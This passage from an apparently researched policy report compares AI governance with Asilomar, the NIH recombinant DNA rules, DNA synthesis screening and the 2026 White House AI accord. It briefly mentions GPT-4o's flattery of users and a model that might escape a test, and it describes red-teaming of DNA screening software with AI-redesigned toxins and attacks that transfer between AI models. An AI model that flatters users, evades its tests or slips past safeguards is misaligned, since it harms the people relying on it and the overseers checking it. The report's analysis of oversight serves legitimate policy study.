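The conference met in February 1975 to decide whether and how the work could resume. Peterson counts 153 participants: 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Some scientists feared that calling any experiment hazardous would turn the pause into a permanent ban. Others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the debate changed when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match, so that participants no longer had to accept or reject the whole field.

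On the last night, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, also explained the legal consequences that scientists and their institutions could face if the research hurt someone. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that the talk frightened its listeners and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment.

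| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining harmless DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
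| Moderate | Copying animal-virus DNA in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The scientists agreed to defer a few experiments because no existing laboratory could contain them safely. These included work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make harmful products.

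The conference's most original idea came from Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, who proposed breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend entirely on walls and careful staff. NIH later defined one grade of weakened strain as having a survival rate outside the laboratory of only about one in 100 million.

If a technician spilled one millilitre of such a culture, containing a billion bacteria, about ten would survive. A ten-litre spill at the same density would leave about 100,000 survivors, so the size of an experiment still mattered. The weakened strains also turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed, according to Grace.

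### From recommendations to conditions on grants

NIH had set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, in response to the letter from Berg and his colleagues. After the conference, the committee began turning the recommendations into detailed rules. Its first full draft was so lax that 48 biologists signed a protest letter, and Berg criticised it too. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, also consulted a second group that included ethicists, students, a judge and a consumer advocate.

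The guidelines that NIH (1976) announced on June 23 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They applied to NIH's own laboratories and to everyone who did recombinant DNA research with its grants or contracts. They prohibited some experiments and assigned each permitted kind one of four levels of physical containment and one of three levels of biological containment. Other federal agencies then adopted the guidelines for the research they funded.

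Institutional biosafety committees at the universities did much of the daily oversight. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot) explains that these committees reviewed certain experiments before they began, and that NIH also had to approve some of them. From December 1978, each committee had to include at least two people who had no connection to the institution and represented the surrounding community. Few AI companies give outsiders a comparable role in their internal reviews.

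The 1978 revision also created a procedure for changing the rules. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting, invited comments, and then announced a decision. As evidence accumulated that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless, NIH gradually relaxed its requirements. About 80% of studies used this strain, and NIH exempted those studies from the guidelines in July 1981 (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

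That year David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group rejected the idea, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Even after most of the original fears had faded, the scientists and lay members who knew the system best did not want to rely on voluntary compliance. When Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their promises, they cited what competitors might do, whereas NIH relaxed its rules because of new evidence that the danger was smaller.

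### Why scientists complied

Funding was the most dependable incentive, because NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. In 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with genetically altered cells without his university's approval. NIH later withdrew some of his grants.

However, NIH had too few staff to monitor laboratories itself, so it depended on the local committees. Peterson also points out an apparent conflict of interest, since NIH was policing research that it funded and wanted to encourage.

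Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that a voluntary consensus was easier to reach at the time of Asilomar because the community was smaller and commercial competition weaker. The leaders of the field who called for the pause included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and several future Nobel laureates. Young scientists who ignored them would have risked their careers. But Watson soon changed his mind and voted against the conference statement.

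Journals provided another way to apply pressure. In 1976 Fredrickson planned to ask editors to have authors describe their containment. Editors could refuse papers that lacked this description, although NIH did not tell them to. This would work on academics, who need to publish, but much less well on a company that keeps its results secret.

Loke notes that the threat of government rules also helped. He considers "pure" self-governance, with almost no role for public bodies, a mistaken idea. Asilomar supports this view, since peer pressure was enough for a short pause in a few kinds of experiment, but lasting compliance came with a public funder, a written rule and a penalty.

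### What bound private firms

The original guidelines did not apply to companies that took no federal money. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, and more than 100 witnesses appeared before Senate and House subcommittees, but none of the bills reached the floor of either chamber. A 1980 bill that would have required companies to notify the government of their work also failed.

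Most companies nonetheless followed the guidelines, according to Johnson. Grace reports that they apparently always did, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives and more money to spend on safety. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because NIH had no authority to inspect private laboratories and might not have heard of a breach.

Companies also had commercial reasons to follow the guidelines. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed them. A drug company that ignored the guidelines therefore risked spending years on a product it could not sell. In January 1980 NIH added a voluntary scheme under which companies could register experiments and have new strains certified, while NIH protected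 their trade secrets.

Some local governments went further. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked for a halt to the riskier work while a board of residents investigated. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the city made these rules law. Several other towns, New York State and Maryland also passed laws.

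Britain avoided this patchwork. Its Health and Safety Commission could enforce the British guidelines in industrial, government and university laboratories alike.

### The bird flu pause

*On Asilomars*, a post from Stanford Law School, describes an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues. Flu researchers tried something similar in 2012, but the outcome was less settled.

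By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people do. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations might start a pandemic, but critics feared that the altered virus could escape or that someone could use the papers as instructions. An American advisory board asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave important details out of the papers.

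In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make the virus more transmissible. They later extended it to about a year. During that time the advisory board reversed its position, and both journals published revised papers that included the methods. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*.

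The pause delayed further experiments and gave governments time to write rules. It came too late to prevent the experiments that had caused the alarm, and it did not settle whether the benefits of such work justify the danger. When the researchers ended the pause in January 2013, they said that colleagues in countries that had not yet set conditions for the work, including the United States, should wait.

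Governments then took over regulation. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted this pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for such dangerous research. Under the order, violators could lose federal grants for up to five years. The order also called for a strategy for research done without federal money, which had remained outside the rules attached to federal funding since the 1970s.

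### The gene-edited children

The case of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui is a harder test, because he deliberately ignored a norm that others had stated clearly. By 2015 a new tool, CRISPR, had made it much easier to edit genes in human embryos, and any change would pass to the edited person's descendants. In January 2015 Berg and Baltimore helped to convene scientists, lawyers and ethicists in California. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, describe the meeting as modelled on Asilomar but more open to ethicists. That December the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

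In November 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. The children's parents had safer ways to avoid passing on the virus, so the girls bore the risk of unintended changes for little medical benefit.

The norm may have deterred other scientists, although nobody can count the experiments they decided against, but it did not stop He. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some urged him not to proceed, but none alerted the public. Baltimore, who chaired the summit where He defended his work, called the case "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

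Scientists condemned He, no journal published his account of the twins, and his university dismissed him, but the heaviest penalties came from the state. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that He and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents, and convicted them of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China later made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime.

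Most of the relevant scientists either attended Asilomar or depended on funders who followed the discussions there. He Jiankui, however, could use private money, work in secret and deceive the people who were supposed to check him. Professional disapproval also mattered less to him because he expected his gene-editing experiment to make him famous.

### Lessons that writers draw for AI

Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, to find out whether AI researchers could learn anything about their own prospects from Asilomar. She found that in both cases the danger was new and hard to estimate, and researchers could not safely learn by letting the worst happen. But senior biologists led the effort at Asilomar, while few prominent AI researchers were then leading a similar effort. Asilomar also dealt with experiments that scientists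 were about to perform, whereas Grace assumed that the main risks from AI were at least fifteen years away. The incidents of 2026 have largely removed this difference in timing.

Grace is cautious about calling the Asilomar conference a success. The feared organisms never appeared, probably because recombinant DNA research was fairly safe anyway. She asks what the precautions would have achieved if the research had been dangerous. Suppose dangerous organisms escaped once a month and the precautions halved that rate. If the organisms caused stomach aches, the precautions would halve the harm. If a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month. A good safety record therefore cannot show that the rules would have coped with a catastrophe.

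Grace also found that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe but worry about everyone else's. Robert Pollack, who first warned Berg, said he would probably have explained away his concerns if the experiment had been his own. AI developers may have the same bias when they judge their own models.

Loke rates Asilomar and the physicists' secrecy of 1939 and 1940 as the most successful of his six cases. He notes that governments usually turned such efforts into rules afterwards. He thinks the AI field may be too large for voluntary agreement, but that the few groups trying to build the most capable systems might manage it. Competition remains a problem, since even a handful of companies can be bitter rivals.

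The most optimistic reading of self-regulation comes from biology. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that the flu controversies and the accidents at federal laboratories seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but argue that the NIH guidelines worked for four decades because researchers were willing to pause exciting work and talk openly with other disciplines, the press and the public. They also call that openness "thus far never replicated", so it is an uncertain basis for expecting AI companies to do the same.

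Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* concludes that oversight and innovation are compatible, but that AI needs stronger public regulation because private companies do most of the work. This is the most important difference between AI and early recombinant DNA research. Berg depended on a public funder, shared his methods and had no product to launch. A frontier developer is more like the biotechnology companies of the late 1970s. It keeps many of its methods secret and raises its own money, so no agency can cut off its grants. It also usually needs no approval before selling its products, whereas drug companies did.

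Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, where AI's effect on biotechnology was one of five themes. An organiser of another theme argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 mindset equated physical containment with safety, which no longer fits organisms meant for release, such as modified crops. The argument also applies to AI, because developers can contain a model during testing but train it in order to release it.

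### The critics' case and the defenders' reply

Critics object to who attended Asilomar and to what the participants agreed to discuss. The organisers invited people mainly through their own networks. They invited one member of Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, but when he could not come they turned down the younger colleague he suggested. Experts in public health and the environment were largely absent, so the people with the most to gain from continuing the research decided how dangerous it was.

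The Asilomar organisers focused on laboratory safety and excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. Other people wanted to ask whether society needed the technology, who would profit from it, and whether it would distract from simpler solutions, such as preventing diabetes instead of making more insulin. By the time the public heard about the issue, the question was how to do the research safely, and rejecting it was hardly an option.

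Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, adds that the scientists mostly assessed experiments they wanted to perform themselves. They left out commercial uses and deliberate misuse, so the narrow agenda may have weakened even the discussion of safety. In 1982 NIH's advisory committee declined to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons on the grounds that an international treaty already did so, but the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was secretly violating it.

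Blue and Hogan extend the criticism to AI. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that now grades AI companies, held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar that produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan argue that the process promoted the institute's concern with the distant future, restricted public participation and strengthened industry's control over the rules. They draw on the scholar Ben Hurlbut, who holds that a democracy should work out what future it wants and then shape technology accordingly, instead of waiting for experts to announce when there is a problem. Inviting a few ethicists would not meet this objection, because the experts would still set the agenda.

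Their argument about industry control fits the institute less well than their argument about participation, since excluding the public from its meetings does not mean it serves the industry. In 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and asked governments to impose one if companies did not agree, but the companies carried on.

Defenders reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. Berg and Baltimore told Grace that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and that the same format would not work for a dispute about values, such as the one over stem cells. Four days of argument about capitalism and human nature would probably have produced no safety rules, and researchers were waiting to do their experiments. The participants did not entirely ignore commerce either, since Berg and colleagues warned in their statement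 that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later.

The defenders can also point out that journalists attended the whole meeting and that the public gained a larger role afterwards, when NIH held open meetings, answered comments and put non-scientists on its committees. But some of the scientists had opposed involving the public, and Cambridge residents got their hearing because their city council demanded one.

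Peterson accepts part of each case. She considers the Asilomar model adequate for estimating the risks of a new technology that nobody has much experience with, but inadequate for deciding whether society should develop or use it. By that standard, AI developers are well placed to work out how a model might escape a test, but they have no special authority to decide whether schools should replace some of their teachers with the model.

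## DNA synthesis screening: the closest industrial parallel

Companies that make DNA to order resemble AI developers more closely than the scientists at Asilomar did. A researcher who needs a gene sends its sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule and ships it within days. The suppliers are private firms that compete for customers and don't depend on grants that a public agency could withdraw.

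Many DNA suppliers practise synthesis screening, which means checking orders and the customers who place them for signs of danger. The supplier pays for the check and loses a sale whenever it refuses an order, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never buy DNA. An AI company is in a similar position when it pays for filters that block questions about weapons. DNA suppliers, like AI developers testing for misuse, have to worry about what a stranger will do with a working product, whereas biologists in 1975 mostly feared accidents in their own laboratories.

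### How a supplier checks an order

Suppliers check both the sequence and the buyer, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. The supplier also checks the customer's identity, whether their institution is legitimate, and whether the stated purpose is plausible. A vaccine laboratory with a long record of work on a virus might receive a flagged gene after answering a few questions, but the supplier would probably refuse the same order from a new customer with no institution.

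Governments publish lists of controlled pathogens and toxins, but these are not organised by sequence, so the industry has had to compile its own database of sequences to screen for, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* reports that an industry working group ran into ambiguities about what counts as a risk when it tried to build a shared set of test sequences.

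False alarms are expensive. Suppose a supplier gets 10,000 orders a month, its screening software flags 2% of them, and an expert needs an hour to resolve each flag. That makes 200 hours of work a month, more than one full-time job. The supplier could avoid most of this cost by setting the software to flag fewer orders, and customers would notice only that their orders arrived sooner.

### The consortium and the companies outside it

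Private groups began working on the problem after scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). The public took notice in 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that such a segment is generally harmless by itself, but the order showed how little some suppliers checked.

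In 2009 five competing suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and adopted a common screening protocol. According to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, members promised to compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a shared database of regulated pathogens and to screen their customers. The five companies had consulted the FBI and other government departments for more than three years, and they invited any company with a significant gene-synthesis business to join.

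The consortium gives prospective members a set of test sequences so they can show that their software works. But each company keeps the details of its system private, and the government's guidance set no target for accuracy, as *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* pointed out in 2019. A buyer could find out that a supplier belonged to the consortium, but not how often the supplier's screening failed.

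GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that the five founders made 80% of all synthesised genes. A later LessWrong post, *More Than Just A, T, C, and G*, estimates that suppliers screen around 80% of orders. Both figures are rough because no federal law required suppliers to report whether they screened.

Measuring coverage by volume can also mislead, because someone planning harm can choose a supplier that doesn't screen. If only the five largest of 50 suppliers screen, and those five make 80% of the genes, screening covers 80% of production but only 10% of suppliers. IFP's 2026 report *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* therefore counts companies, and estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. It also argues that incomplete coverage can still deter people who cannot tell which suppliers screen.

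The consortium cannot make anyone join, and a supplier that skips screening saves money and can undercut the consortium's members. The same incentive weakens safety promises in AI. Free tools reduce the saving, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, offers open-source screening software. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, are a newer gap because no supplier sees the order. Monrad and colleagues (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

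### AI-redesigned toxins and a confidential repair

Screening software mostly checks for resemblance to known sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked whether AI protein-design tools could produce versions of a toxin that the software would miss. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann generated thousands of digital variants of the toxin ricin and tested them with two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Microsoft reports that existing filters did not detect them.

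Horvitz took the finding to a workshop in October 2023. There the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised against distributing the paper, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The researchers kept the result confidential while they looked for a fix.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the full exercise two years later in *Science*, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the team created roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins and sent them to four developers of screening software. The team was red teaming the screening software rather than an AI model, and did all of the work on computers without making the toxins.

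*Made-to-order bioweapons?*, the journal's own news story, reports that one tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins before the repair. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that after the repair the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures rated as more likely to work like the original protein. The improvement was large, but the two figures cannot be compared directly because the first describes the worst tool and the second is an average across tools for the most worrying designs.

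The remaining 3% matters less than a similar failure rate in a chatbot would. If the software independently flags each dangerous order with 97% probability, a customer has only a 3% chance of getting one through before the first flag, and once an order is flagged, the supplier knows whom to investigate. Someone attacking a chatbot can often open a new account and keep trying.

It is also unclear how many of the designs would have worked. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this by making redesigned versions of harmless proteins in a laboratory. They concluded that current design tools could not reliably keep a protein active while hiding it from screening software, and that checking the designs took considerable time, money and skill.

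In July 2026 the original team published a harder test of the repaired software, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of the four tools performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. But the researchers expect sequence-based screening to become less effective as design tools get better. They want software that predicts what a sequence does, but report that none is ready for everyday use.

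Many of these researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, so they have a commercial interest in showing that screening works. The laboratory study included staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, but shared some authors with the *Science* paper. But the companies did let an outsider look for serious faults in their products and then put their names to the results.

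The repair took ten months. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and followed software companies' practice of telling the people who can fix a newly discovered flaw, repairing it, and publishing afterwards. The team had to decide whom it could safely tell. Jacob Beal, who worked on the repair at the research company RTX BBN, reasoned that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. The group met regularly for months and sent its patch to DNA suppliers around the world before publishing, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

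Publishing the work created another problem because other scientists normally need the data to check a paper. The team divided the material by sensitivity, and researchers who want the most dangerous parts, including the designs, must apply to IBBIS (AIChE, *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity*, 2025). Neither Microsoft nor the suppliers decide who gets access.

AI developers may also be able to help suppliers. Google DeepMind has built a prototype watermark for AI-generated proteins, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as an aid to screening. The watermark would mark only designs from tools whose developers had adopted it.

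### From voluntary guidance to conditions on funding

The US government published its first screening guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010, after the consortium had written its protocol. A later version also recommended that makers of benchtop machines check sequences and customers, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, part of the federal health department. California's legislature passed a bill requiring scientists to buy genes from suppliers that screen, but the governor vetoed it, objecting to a patchwork of state and federal rules, according to *Peptide Toxins as Biothreats and the Potential for AI Systems*.

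In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that publicly stated they followed its screening rules. *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* notes that an executive order on AI had called for the framework. *Is that DNA dangerous*, written by two developers of screening software, argued that the rule would make screening easier to justify in an industry under pressure to cut costs, because screening could now help a supplier win customers.

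That incentive depended on the rule lasting. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the framework revised or replaced. Two months later, ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned that policy swings between administrations could undermine the market incentive, and urged Congress to write the funding condition into law. The White House missed the order's deadline by 15 months.

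It published the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on November 5, 2026. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes what a supplier must do to qualify:

- pass orders above a minimum length through a screening system that NIST has verified
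- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will write the standards and red-team both the screening systems and the suppliers. This is a substantial change from 2024, when suppliers could certify their own compliance. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

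The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with federally funded customers may screen everyone because running two systems is inconvenient, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy also does not require owners of existing benchtop machines to replace them, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting. NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get enough money to do it. The health department's public list of approved suppliers will help honest buyers, but it will also make it easier for anyone to tell which suppliers screen.

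Biosecurity specialists mostly welcomed the policy anyway. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but only one measure among many. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in either a natural or a deliberate pandemic.

As of December 2026, the United States has a detailed policy that comes fully into force in October 2027, but no law requiring every supplier to screen. Bipartisan bills are pending in both chambers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Senate bill from Cotton and Klobuchar that would cover every supplier selling to American customers and add audits and adversarial tests. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31 and is in committee, according to PolicySoup's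 *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

Major American suppliers support a law that would require screening across the whole market. Companies that already screen have little to lose from such a law, and they would no longer have to compete with firms that don't screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support among the reasons for the issue's political momentum, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. She adds that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

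### AI and the life sciences compared

| | AI development | Recombinant DNA research | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse access | The developer, unless it has published the model's weights | NIH and local biosafety committees | Each supplier |
| Funding lever | Weak, because most money is private | Strong, because NIH paid for most projects | Indirect, through federally funded buyers |
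| Size of the field | A few frontier developers and many firms that build on their models | Small in 1975, much larger later | Few suppliers of complex genes, many smaller firms |
| Agreement on the hazard | Fairly wide for weapons, poor for many other harms | Wide enough for shared precautions, despite disputes about their strictness | Wide for known pathogens and toxins, less for unfamiliar sequences |
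| Ability to contain or recall | Possible for closed models, impossible for published weights | Good containment in laboratories, no recall after an escape | Refusal before shipping, no reliable recall afterwards |
| Professional licensing | None | None for researchers in general, though doctors need a licence to treat patients | None for staff, but federal approval for suppliers to funded buyers from 2027 |
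| Incident reporting | Some legal duties in California and the EU, otherwise mostly voluntary | Accident reports to NIH from funded institutions | Reports of flagged orders to federal authorities under the new policy |
| Law behind the norm | EU law and some state laws, no general US federal law | Funding conditions and some local laws | Funding conditions, with wider US bills pending |

The comparison with DNA synthesis is weakest on the type of hazard. A DNA supplier checks each order against a list of known dangers and can refuse it before shipping anything. An AI developer sells a general-purpose system whose harmful uses nobody can list in full. A filter for questions about pathogens works much like synthesis screening, but no list of forbidden requests would have caught the flattery in GPT-4o. Screening is also designed for danger that comes from the customer, and the Hugging Face breach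 involved no malicious customer.

Refusing an order also costs a DNA supplier much less than delaying a major release costs an AI company. A supplier that turns away one order in a thousand loses about 0.1% of its sales. An AI company that holds back its main model for three months could lose a quarter of that model's sales for the year, and some customers might not return. Suppliers' willingness to screen is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would delay a major release.

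AI companies could copy the consortium's entrance test fairly easily. The Frontier Model Forum could ask its members to test their models on a shared, confidential set of requests for help with weapons and show that their safeguards block nearly all of them. The test would cover only one kind of harm, and the forum would have to keep changing the requests so that companies could not train on them.

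The Microsoft study is a better model for faults that several companies share. Attacks on one AI model often work on others, as Gray Swan's 2026 contest showed, so a repair at one company can leave its rivals vulnerable to the same attack. The forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, but the DNA suppliers and software developers also repaired their systems together, measured the results on the same test, and gave an outside body control of the sensitive data. This may have been easier for them because a competitor learns little of commercial value from a list of redesigned toxins, while a successful attack on an AI model can reveal how its developer built the safeguards.

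Customer checks would also work for the most dangerous abilities of closed models, but not for models whose weights are published. A developer could offer advanced help with virology only to people at verified laboratories and give everyone else a more limited version. This would require some users to give up privacy and would exclude capable researchers without an institution.

Governments could also attach conditions to their spending, as the new screening policy does, by requiring agencies and universities to buy AI only from developers that have passed an outside test. This would influence private companies without a licensing law. But AI developers can sell to millions of private customers, so many could afford to lose the government-funded ones.

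## Auditors, standards bodies and laws behind the voluntary practices

American DNA suppliers that want federally funded customers will soon have to let a government agency test their screening. The White House asked less of AI developers. On September 29, 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, six companies signed a voluntary accord to monitor their most capable models and hire outsiders to check the monitoring.

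### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. President Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign the accord.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control and audit:

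1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
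4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is close to the Three Lines Model with an outside reviewer added. It improves on the 2023 commitments in two ways. Those mostly concerned new models being prepared for release, whereas the accord's first layer applies during training. The companies also agreed to outside checks of their controls as well as their models.

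Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which matters because the commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a broken public promise can count as deception.

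The signatories left room for future laws but disagree about how soon those should come. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Basu contrasts him with David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, who presented the accord as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

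| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim, not a firm commitment) |

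The December list names SpaceX instead of xAI, which the September reports named, but the signatory is the same. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, so the White House now names the parent company.

### What the accord leaves open

The companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but none for completing an audit. A company could sign a contract on December 30, receive the first report two years later, and still meet every published deadline.

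It is also awkward that the companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to set their own minimum standards, because auditors normally compare what a company does with a standard. An auditor hired first might persuade a company to set a stricter standard, or might find that the company has written one it already meets.

Each company chooses and pays its auditor, and neither the accord nor the December statement requires anyone to publish the findings. The auditor reports to the board committee, and how much this helps depends on the board. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes, so the directors on an independent committee would owe their seats to the executive whose decisions they review.

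Nobody in the four layers has explicit power to stop a release. The board committee must make sure the company fixes problems, but the company could release a model first and fix them afterward. Even if the company selling the homework tutor followed the accord exactly, its auditor could report in August that the self-harm filter did not work, and the tutor could still reach schools in September.

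### A standards authority on the model of FINRA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could fill some of these gaps, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, though the plan is a second choice. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with advice from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By then Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and an American-led body, but not on the federal government's role in it.

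A draft executive order then stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes this to opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that they were working on it, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

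The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also work out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. This could be its most useful job, since researchers who score those promises have had to invent their own definitions of compliance. The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members think the government's testing centre has too few resources to do this.

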